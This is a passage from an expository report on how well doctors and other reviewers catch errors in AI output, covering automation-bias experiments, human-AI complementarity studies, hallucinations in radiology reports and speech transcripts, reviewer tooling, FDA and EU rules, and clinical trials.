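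Other experiments have measured how wrong advice affects doctors, and the effects seem to range from mild to alarming. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, examined how incorrect suggestions affected radiologists. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

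Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases, and a real product with that error rate would not last long in a clinic. The readers also knew that no patient depended on their answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often this would happen in a given hospital.

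Wrong advice from a person may mislead reviewers about as much as wrong advice from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Kim and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in brain scans from 20 patients. The radiologists read each scan with and without marks from real software, at least four weeks apart. The software produced at least one false alarm in half of the scans. The three least experienced readers rated the site of a false alarm as certainly clear in 19 of 30 ratings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these harmless sites with the software, compared with nine without it. The three most experienced readers rated the sites as certainly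 clear in 19 of 30 ratings both times.

The same inexperienced readers found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. Following the software often helped them, so a hospital that taught them to distrust it might lose some of that gain. But each group had only three readers, so one person's habits could shift the results considerably.

In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for DNA sequencing, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true percentage. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the model's side of the threshold. They corrected an error in 29 cases and abandoned a correct assessment in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments with AI. On average, though, the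 experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages when they had seen the model's estimate.

A rate of 7% sounds much better than the mammography results, but it comes from a different kind of division.

| Study | What the rate counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, RSR | Right answers kept | Decisions where the physician was first right and the AI wrong | 64.6% |
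| Chanda and colleagues, catch rate worked out from the counts | Right final answers | All decisions where the AI was wrong | 34% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings | Readings with a wrong suggestion | 19.8% to 45.5%, by experience |
| Kim and colleagues | Ratings of "certainly clear" | Ratings of sites with a false alarm | 23.3% to 63.3%, by experience |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct assessments abandoned for wrong advice | All assessments with AI, including those where it was right | 7% |

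In the dermatology study, physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times. That is 35% of the 48 decisions where this could happen, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions, the denominator used in the pathology study. The 2.3% is about a third of the pathologists' 7%, but this may be because CORA was wrong less often or the questions were easier, rather than because dermatologists are better at resisting bad advice.

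Changing the denominator would not make the studies fully comparable either, because they count different errors. Kim and colleagues looked at false alarms, while Dratsch and colleagues looked at wrong categories. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts automation bias only in responses to wrong suggestions, and includes wrong recommendations for treatment or follow-up as well as wrong ratings. A table ranking professions by automation bias would mostly reflect these differences in measurement.

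### When a person and a model beat either alone

A reviewer is a useful safeguard only if she improves the model's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compiles 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is essentially human review.

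Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation, made it possible to pool results from very different tasks. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

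One experiment in the collection found both patterns using the same design. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. They did not test this, but the dermatology results are consistent with it, since physicians scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with CORA, still below the 87.5% CORA scored alone.

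The type of task mattered as well. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results available, it was not statistically different from zero. Drafting an X-ray report or a news summary looks like creation, but deciding whether to approve the draft is a choice between options, so it is unclear which figure applies to review.

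Most of those experiments predate today's generative models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included a test of the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Results also varied enormously between experiments in both collections, so a particular hospital can't tell from an average whether its reviewers help.

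Requiring a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two working alone is a demanding standard, and many organisations can't use the AI alone anyway. For a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge, it may be enough that doctors work better with the tool than without it. But that is a different purpose from having doctors correct the AI's work.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, where a human check should be most valuable. Seeing the model's output raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly, but on those it had answered wrongly, the change was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

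### Why vigilance drops

The share of errors a reviewer catches can fall because errors are rare, she is short of time, or the model has been right for weeks.

People miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, and this effect is well documented in searches without AI. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, miss rates fell and false alarms rose. Some of this was sensible, because the students knew the proportion in advance and an ambiguous cell is more likely to be harmless when few cells are cancerous. In the review formula, rare errors would lower both c and f, so a reviewer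 would miss more errors but also spoil fewer correct outputs.

The exact figure comes from students sorting cells and shouldn't be applied to radiologists checking drafts. The tendency to miss rare items still matters, because a good model makes errors much rarer than one in ten. Adding reviewers would not automatically solve the problem. In the same data, a majority vote of seven students missed even more of the rare cells than a typical student did, because the students were all biased in the same direction.

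Better models can therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of checking highly accurate output can rise for this reason, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant goes up as the AI improves. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 65% of them, so 17.5 slip through. If a new model makes only 25 errors but reviewers catch just 30%, the same number slip through. *Flow-by-Flow* also points out that if AI triples the number of applications an agency receives while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals go up by half.

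The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The experts abandoned correct assessments for wrong advice 19 times out of 280 both with and without the countdown. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could easily be chance. Across all assessments, the experts also moved closer to the model's figure when they had to hurry. A countdown is unlike a normal working day, in which the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting. Earlier research outside medicine is divided, and some studies found that people relied on automation less when time was short.

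A good track record is the hardest cause to isolate. To build trust, Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions and Kim and colleagues with five correct examples. Neither experiment included a group that skipped this stage, so neither can show how much the correct answers contributed. The radiologists' comments in the aneurysm study suggest that a good track record may matter. Many assumed that commercial software must have been tuned to find nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss, though readers also remarked that having such software encourages complacency.

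Reviewers' trust can also grow without another look at the evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the AI had sometimes drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

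Experience may not correct this, because a reviewer usually learns only about the errors she catches. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and she catches a third of its errors, she will notice mistakes in fewer than 2% of its outputs, and its error rate will seem to her about a third of what it is.

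## Why images, audio and video are harder to check than text

To find an error, a reviewer has to compare the output with its source. If the source is a document, she can search it for a name or put the relevant passage next to the output. She can't search an X-ray for the word "pneumothorax", and she has to listen to a recording at roughly the speed people spoke. The model also converts the source into numbers before it writes, which may lose information that she can see or hear.

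### From a picture to a sentence

Software first shrinks the picture to a size the model accepts. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests how medical models react to changes in wording and images, used blank images of 224 by 224 pixels. A chest X-ray can measure 3,000 pixels along one side, so if it were shrunk to that size, each pixel would replace a square of about 13 by 13 original pixels. The thin line that marks a small pneumothorax can disappear as a result. Many models accept larger images, but a hospital would need to know its own model's limit.

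An encoder then typically cuts the picture into patches and converts them into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. In the tool described in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, the language model receives these image tokens, the text the radiologist has written so far, and a short list of findings that a separate program has predicted from the X-ray. The model uses all three to choose each next word, so a wrong item in the list can end up in the report as a well-written sentence. The researchers found that the suggestions clearly depended on the image, but that language patterns could also influence them.

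With video, software usually passes only some of the frames to the model. If the model receives one frame per second, it can miss a gesture that lasts half a second. Draft One, the police tool, uses none of the images.

### From a recording to a transcript

OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, processes sound in 30-second windows, and software pads shorter clips to fill them. Like the Northwestern X-ray model, it pairs an encoder with a decoder that is a language model. Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that when a window contains little or no speech, the decoder produces text that was common in its training. The decoder has no token for silence, so it can only represent silence by ending its output, which it does unreliably.

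Automatic transcription can also drop words. Some systems first run a voice activity detector, which removes what it classifies as silence and may remove quiet speech too. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023. Most of the services dropped fillers such as "um", and Whisper sometimes dropped repeated words. This makes a transcript easier to read, but a lawyer may want to know that a witness hesitated before answering.

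### The errors a reviewer faces

An AI-drafted radiology report can include a finding that isn't in the image or omit one that is. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both errors. For a 35-year-old man with fluid around his left lung, a model called MedVersa reported the fluid correctly but added a pneumothorax that he didn't have. Another patient had a large pneumothorax on the right, and a model called Lingshu left it out of its report.

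A draft can also put a real finding on the wrong side or in the wrong place. Lim and colleagues' raters counted a wrong side as a detection error, but the published results don't report these errors separately. *PSF-Med* points to a possible cause. When the researchers swapped in another patient's image, one model changed its answers to questions about location only 22.4% of the time. Some of those patients may have had the finding in the same place, but a model that changes its answers so rarely is bound to be wrong about others.

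The text that accompanies an image sometimes contradicts it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues gave models 696 sentences from X-ray reports, 576 of them with a planted error, and asked whether each sentence described the image (*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, 2026). When the scoring gave correct and incorrect sentences equal weight, two of the better models did not measurably outperform a language model that had no image. A second model may therefore be unreliable for checking whether a caption fits its picture.

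A model can also answer from the wording of the question and ignore the image. In the same study, LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "Yes" to every question regardless of which X-ray came with it.

The most notorious errors in transcripts are words that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) played Whisper a clip of a speaker retelling a story about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

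Words in a transcript can also be attributed to the wrong speaker. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was talking about her mother's death, and Whisper inserted "My wife, whom I loved so much." A reader would wrongly attribute the line to her or to another speaker. Real words can be misattributed too, especially when people talk over each other.

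Newer speech models built on general language models make some errors of their own. According to *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026), they sometimes translate speech instead of transcribing it, or carry out a spoken command instead of writing it down.

### Five report generators in an emergency department

Lim and colleagues collected chest X-rays from 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or breathing symptoms and had a CT scan the same day. Five models each wrote a report on every X-ray, making 2,868 reports with the radiologists' originals. Three chest radiologists rated every report against its image, in random order and without knowing its source, which gave 1,434 ratings per source.

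| Source | Hallucinations | Serious misses | Clear language | Pneumothoraces reported, out of 9 | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 78.1% | 7 | 5 |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 82.9% | 7 | 10 |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 69.7% | 2 | 275 |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 88.0% | 0 | 32 |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 88.4% | 4 | 46 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 78.4% | 5 | 19 |

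For the hallucination rates, the raters counted only information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image or a reference to the patient's history. By this definition, MedVersa's false pneumothorax was not a hallucination, but its statement in another report about communication with a physician was. A radiologist can't check that kind of statement by examining the X-ray more closely.

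AIRead's results are impressive, and its hallucination rate was statistically indistinguishable from the radiologists'. However, at least one author is affiliated with its maker, Soombit.ai. The radiologists may also have done worse than usual because a national doctors' strike increased their workload during part of the study. But some of them may have seen the CT scan before finalising the report, which would have helped them.

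The column on clear language is the most worrying for a reviewer, because Lingshu and MedVersa had the clearest reports, yet raters found a serious miss in 43.0% of ratings for Lingshu and 25.9% for MedVersa. Longer reports also take more work to check, since a reviewer has to compare each additional statement with the image. MedGemma's reports were typically 55 times as long as the radiologists'.

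### How often speech models invent words

In the spring of 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview clips through Whisper and found invented text in the transcripts of 187, or 1.4%. They ran clips twice, looked for extra text that differed between the runs, and confirmed the cases by hand. The count is probably too low, because this method missed invented text that was the same in both runs. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up relationship. The rate of invented text was higher for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses, than for other speakers (1.7% against 1.2%).

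By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. Koenecke and colleagues found nothing comparable when they ran the same clips through five other companies' services, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected those clips because Whisper failed on them, which biased the comparison in favour of the other services.

More recent work shows that the problem is wider. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark invented words in seven models' transcripts of company earnings calls. Three of the models were from Nvidia. All seven invented words in between 21.4% and 43.8% of the clips. These rates are much higher than a normal user would see, because the researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed. They also excluded clips in which people spoke at the same time. Most of the inventions were short,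 everyday phrases. Six of the seven models sometimes invented the word "yes", which is harmless in an earnings call but could read as an admission in a police interview.

The rate depends heavily on the recording:

| Study | Model | Recording | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Whisper, 2023 | Interviews | 1.4% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Silence with room noise | 61.9% |
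| Barański and colleagues | Seven models | Difficult clips from earnings calls | 21.4% to 43.8% |

Other models have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that two newer models rarely invented anything in the cleaner of two test collections, but did so in up to 20% of cases on noisy phone calls. So a newsroom that tests its software on studio interviews will learn little about how well it transcribes a call from a busy street.

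Automatic detection can't yet replace listening to the recording. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper large-v3 found 58.5% of the clips with invented text in their transcripts, and only 53.9% of the clips it flagged had any. A good overall accuracy score doesn't rule out invented text either, since some appeared in transcripts that were almost entirely correct.

### Answers without the picture

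Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models from late 2025 questions about images they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. The same thing can happen by accident when an upload fails.

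Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six standard sets of questions about images and videos. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This shows that many of the questions can be answered from their text alone, but not that the models ignore images and videos when they have them.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested that directly by keeping the question and changing the X-ray. If a model correctly answers that an X-ray shows fluid around the lung, its answer should change when the new X-ray shows no fluid. It should stay the same when the new X-ray comes from another patient who also has fluid. Four of the systems clearly used the image, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the finding was reversed. They also changed 18% to 26% when the finding stayed the same.

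A language model with no access to the images scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, higher than two models that were given the images. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. All the AI systems were freely downloadable, so the strongest commercial models might do better.

Other tests found that models rely more on the image, at least for some questions. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), small models lost 6.9 to 19.6 percentage points of accuracy on medical questions when the researchers removed the images. *SurgCheck* (2026) found that a model could often use the wording to answer questions about what a surgeon was doing, but needed the image for questions about spatial relations. A hospital would therefore have to test the kinds of questions its staff ask.

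A reviewer can't tell from a single draft whether a model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point and therefore compares a model's answers with and without an image. The model's confidence doesn't help much either. Lotfinia and colleagues found that models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the X-ray than when it didn't.

### The cost of checking a recording

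Checking every word of a 60-minute interview takes at least an hour, and longer if the reviewer stops to make corrections. Linking each sentence to its timestamp lets her check only the sentences that matter. If it takes 20 seconds to open a link, listen and compare, an editor can check 12 quotations in four minutes. If she needs to check more than 180 sentences, listening to the whole recording is quicker.

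Random spot checks are much less useful for finding rare errors. If six of the 600 sentences are invented and she checks 30 at random, which takes ten minutes, she has about a 27% chance of hearing at least one of the six. To raise that chance to 95%, she would have to check about 235 sentences, which would take 78 minutes. She should instead choose sentences by what would happen if they were wrong, starting with quotations, names, numbers and anything that sounds like an admission.

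### Why omissions don't show in the output

Links can't solve the problem of omissions, because a missing sentence has no text to link from. Suppose two recordings are identical except that in one of them a witness adds, "I never signed it." If the model leaves that sentence out, it produces the same transcript for both. A reviewer who has only the transcript can't tell the two cases apart, however carefully she reads. She must either approve both transcripts and miss the omission, or reject both, including the correct one. An answer with no question before it might make her suspicious, but fluent text often has no such gap.

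The same reasoning applies to an X-ray report that doesn't mention a pneumothorax. It also means that a model that invents less isn't necessarily easier to check. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that its developers had trained to output nothing when nobody was speaking. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips, compared with 61.9% for the standard large-v3 model. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that people or synthetic voices had really spoken, compared with 69.8%. It therefore made fewer errors that a reviewer can catch by playing the audio behind a line of the transcript, and more omissions, which don't show in the transcript. Zolkepli's own version avoided this trade-off. Trained on both silence and spoken examples of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, it wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases.

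### What the reviewer needs to have open

Reviewers need the complete source file because they can't find omissions without it. For a police report, this means the video as well as the audio. They also need a link from each statement to the part of the source it relies on, such as a few seconds of sound or a region of an X-ray. The link should include some of the surrounding material, since a quotation can be accurate word for word and still misrepresent the answer it came from.

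Finally, the reviewer needs to see the input as the model processed it, including the shrunken image, selected frames or trimmed audio, and the prompt text. A radiologist usually looks at the original X-ray in her own viewer, where it would display normally even if the upload to the model had failed. If the software also showed the model's input, she would see that the image was missing, despite the confident report.

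## Review of AI output in healthcare

A radiologist can check an AI-drafted report against the X-ray on her screen. A family doctor who signs an AI-written visit note mostly checks it against her memory of the consultation, and she may have seen several other patients since then. Other doctors will rely on both the report and the note.

### An X-ray report from draft to signature

Northwestern's radiologists start from a complete draft, whereas the tool tested in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* offers text in smaller pieces. The radiologist first corrects a short list of findings that the model proposes, then starts typing. Suggested continuations appear in grey, and she presses Tab to accept one or keeps typing to discard it. The tool shows a continuation only when the model assigns the next words a probability above 50%.

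Three radiologists each reported on 50 chest X-rays with and without this tool. They accepted 59% of its suggestions, and their average writing time was 105 seconds with the tool and 114 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologist who accepted the largest share of suggestions (68%) wrote 27% faster with the tool. The one who accepted the smallest share (41%) took 9% longer, which could also be due to chance, but rated the tool four out of five for speeding up the writing. Hospitals should therefore time the work as well as asking staff whether the tool makes them faster.

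Reports that had taken a long time to write without the tool took 18% less time with it, while the quicker ones took 13% more. Part of this pattern would appear even if the tool had no effect. A report that took unusually long on one attempt, perhaps because the radiologist was tired, will tend to take less time on the other.

The researchers judged quality with software that compared each report with the original in the database, and they found no significant loss in accuracy. They did not count how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, so the 59% acceptance rate doesn't show how well the radiologists checked them.

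The tool logged every acceptance and modification. Such a log can help developers improve a model, but only if someone sorts the corrections, because the amount of editing is a poor guide to its importance. A hospital that tracked only the share of altered text would treat a forty-word edit to match the department's house style as a bigger problem than a one-word correction from "no pneumothorax" to "small pneumothorax".

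Some AI errors happen before there is a draft report to correct. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides radiology work into nine stages, from ordering the examination to following up with the patient, and writing the report is the eighth. By then, AI may already have helped choose the type of scan or set the order in which radiologists read the images. If an urgent X-ray was wrongly placed at the bottom of the list, correcting the draft report can't undo the delay for the patient.

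### A visit note from recording to signature

To produce a visit note, an app typically records the consultation with the patient's consent. A speech model transcribes the recording, and a language model arranges the content under headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it into the patient's record. The final note includes the doctor's edits, but whether the draft, transcript or recording are kept depends on the product and the clinic's settings.

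The doctor has an advantage over most reviewers because she took part in the conversation. Suppose a patient mentions that he stopped his blood thinner last week because of nosebleeds, but the draft lists the drug among his current medicines. Unless the doctor remembers what he said and corrects the draft, a surgeon may plan an operation around a drug the patient no longer takes. The draft can also omit things that nobody said aloud, such as a swollen ankle that the doctor saw but did not mention.

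A clinician who reviews AI-generated notes from twenty 15-minute consultations a day can't replay all five hours of audio. Reading the notes alone takes 40 minutes, at two minutes each. Links from each note to the transcript help the clinician check a dose or a date, but not find information missing from the note.

In a trial published in 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA Health randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. One scribe, Nabla, reduced time spent on notes by about 10% relative to the control group, while the other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no statistically detectable difference. Physicians reported that the scribes' drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

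These results are useful to a clinic deciding whether to buy a scribe, but they don't show how well doctors review its notes. Time spent in a note includes reading, correcting and writing, so it can fall because the draft was good or because the doctor barely read it. A survey of physicians can only reveal errors they noticed. Edit rates have the same weakness as in radiology, since a doctor who changes nothing may have had a perfect draft or no time to check it.

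To measure the catch rate, an auditor needs the recording, the draft and the signed note. Suppose she finds 60 errors in 200 drafts, and 24 of them are still in the signed notes. The doctors corrected the other 36, so the catch rate is 60%. Without the drafts, she would find the 24 remaining errors but couldn't tell how many others the doctors had corrected. A clinic that deletes recordings to protect patients' privacy would have to do this audit on a sample before deleting them.

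### When US law requires reviewable software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016, Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude some software that supports clinical decisions, so makers can sell that software without FDA review. The FDA's current guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), replaces a 2022 version.

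Two FDA officials explain the exclusion in a presentation, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends options.
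4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker state the software's purpose, its intended users and the information it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. With each output, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and identify what is unknown. A doctor might see, for example, that an antibiotic recommendation takes the patient's symptoms into account but that no allergy history was available.

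Software for urgent decisions is less likely to qualify for the exclusion, because a doctor in a hurry can't weigh other information and is more likely to follow the software. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from ordinary clinical data. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this program. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth criterion and remains a regulated device.

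Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the third criterion, which requires software to offer options. Under a policy that covers the heart program, the FDA now intends to overlook this if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

In one of the officials' examples, a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation can benefit from this policy. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it fails the first criterion, however thoroughly the radiologist reviews its output. A tool that drafts reports from X-rays therefore can't use the exclusion. An AI scribe that only writes down a conversation is probably outside the device rules, but one that also proposes a diagnosis would have to meet the four criteria.

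Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the fourth criterion applies to the product and does not guarantee that anyone performs the review. It also applies only to software whose maker wants to avoid regulation. The maker of a regulated device can seek permission for it to be used without a specialist reviewing its output, and some makers have.

### One medical device under two EU laws

In the EU, AI in medical devices must comply with both device law and the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI system can be high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one. The Act also makes this conditional on device law requiring an outside body to assess the product. X-ray software will usually meet both conditions. An AI scribe that only documents what people said may not be a medical device, in which case the Act's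 high-risk duties would not apply to it through this route.

When legislators amended the Act this year, they left medical devices under both the Act and device law. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, had lobbied for the AI requirements to be written into device law so that companies would have only one set of rules to follow. The amendment did this for machinery, which is still subject to the requirements because the Commission must now add them to the machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

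The dispute is partly about paperwork. Team-NB, the association of organisations that assess medical devices, points out in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that one combined assessment covers both the AI Act and medical device law. It also argues that moving devices out of the Act's direct reach would not have changed developers' obligations, since the same requirements would have reappeared in device law. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) is more critical and describes the two regimes as overlapping.

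*A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that could still take medical devices off the list to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the Commission would then set AI requirements under device law, taking the Act's high-risk chapter into account.

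This matters more for hospitals than the manufacturers' complaint suggests, because that chapter includes Article 26, which requires hospitals to staff their reviews properly. Device law mostly regulates manufacturers. Unless the new rules included an equivalent duty for hospitals, the proposal could keep the software requirements but remove the staffing requirement.

Even before the high-risk duties for devices take effect in August 2028, device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents. But a radiologist who corrects a dangerous draft has prevented the incident, so the manufacturer may never hear of the error unless the hospital reports it.

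### What the trials measured

Doctors working with AI have outperformed those working without it in several randomised trials. None of the three best-known recent trials measured how often doctors caught the AI's errors.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tests AI systems on 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. Errors include both harmful recommendations and failures to recommend something the patient needs, and a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. The AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases.

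For a later version, the researchers ran a randomised study in April 2026 in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote 606 management plans. Each physician handled six cases: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Physicians scored higher with both kinds of AI access than without AI, but lower than many AI systems working alone. Some never used the AI available to them, and those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average. They also left out many appropriate recommendations it gave.

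Wu and colleagues calculated that physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4, if they had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans. The scoring penalised harmful recommendations, so the average gain already accounts for the model's mistakes. This result challenges the view that review is mainly a way to stop bad advice. But an average can hide a rare dangerous recommendation, and the study did not test whether physicians would have noticed one. The harm scores also come from experts' ratings of written plans, not from patient outcomes.

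Another trial tested whether the doctor or the AI should give a diagnosis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. Some saw the answer from a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. Others answered first, showed the AI their answer and could then revise it. The AI could also compare the two opinions and criticise each diagnosis.

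Physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second. Without AI, physicians averaged 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The 75% came from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so part of their gain may have come from taking a second look. The difference between the two orders could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect treatment most directly, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first.

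Doctors can answer first to avoid anchoring on the AI, but in this study the AI then anchored on the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases in which the doctor answered first, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Instructing the AI to disregard the doctor's answer did not reliably prevent this. A safer design would have the AI record its opinion before receiving the doctor's, even if the doctor sees that opinion only after answering.

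When the AI went second, scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These declines show that AI advice can make a good answer worse, but Everett and colleagues did not plant errors or report how often physicians rejected wrong advice. In one transcript, a participant pointed out that the AI had said the patient had a fever when the case described none.

Sánchez describes a trial that deliberately planted errors in AI suggestions. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Some received suggestions with clinically significant mistakes in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. Training did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training helped.

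The largest of these trials, MASAI, took place in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. In one group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

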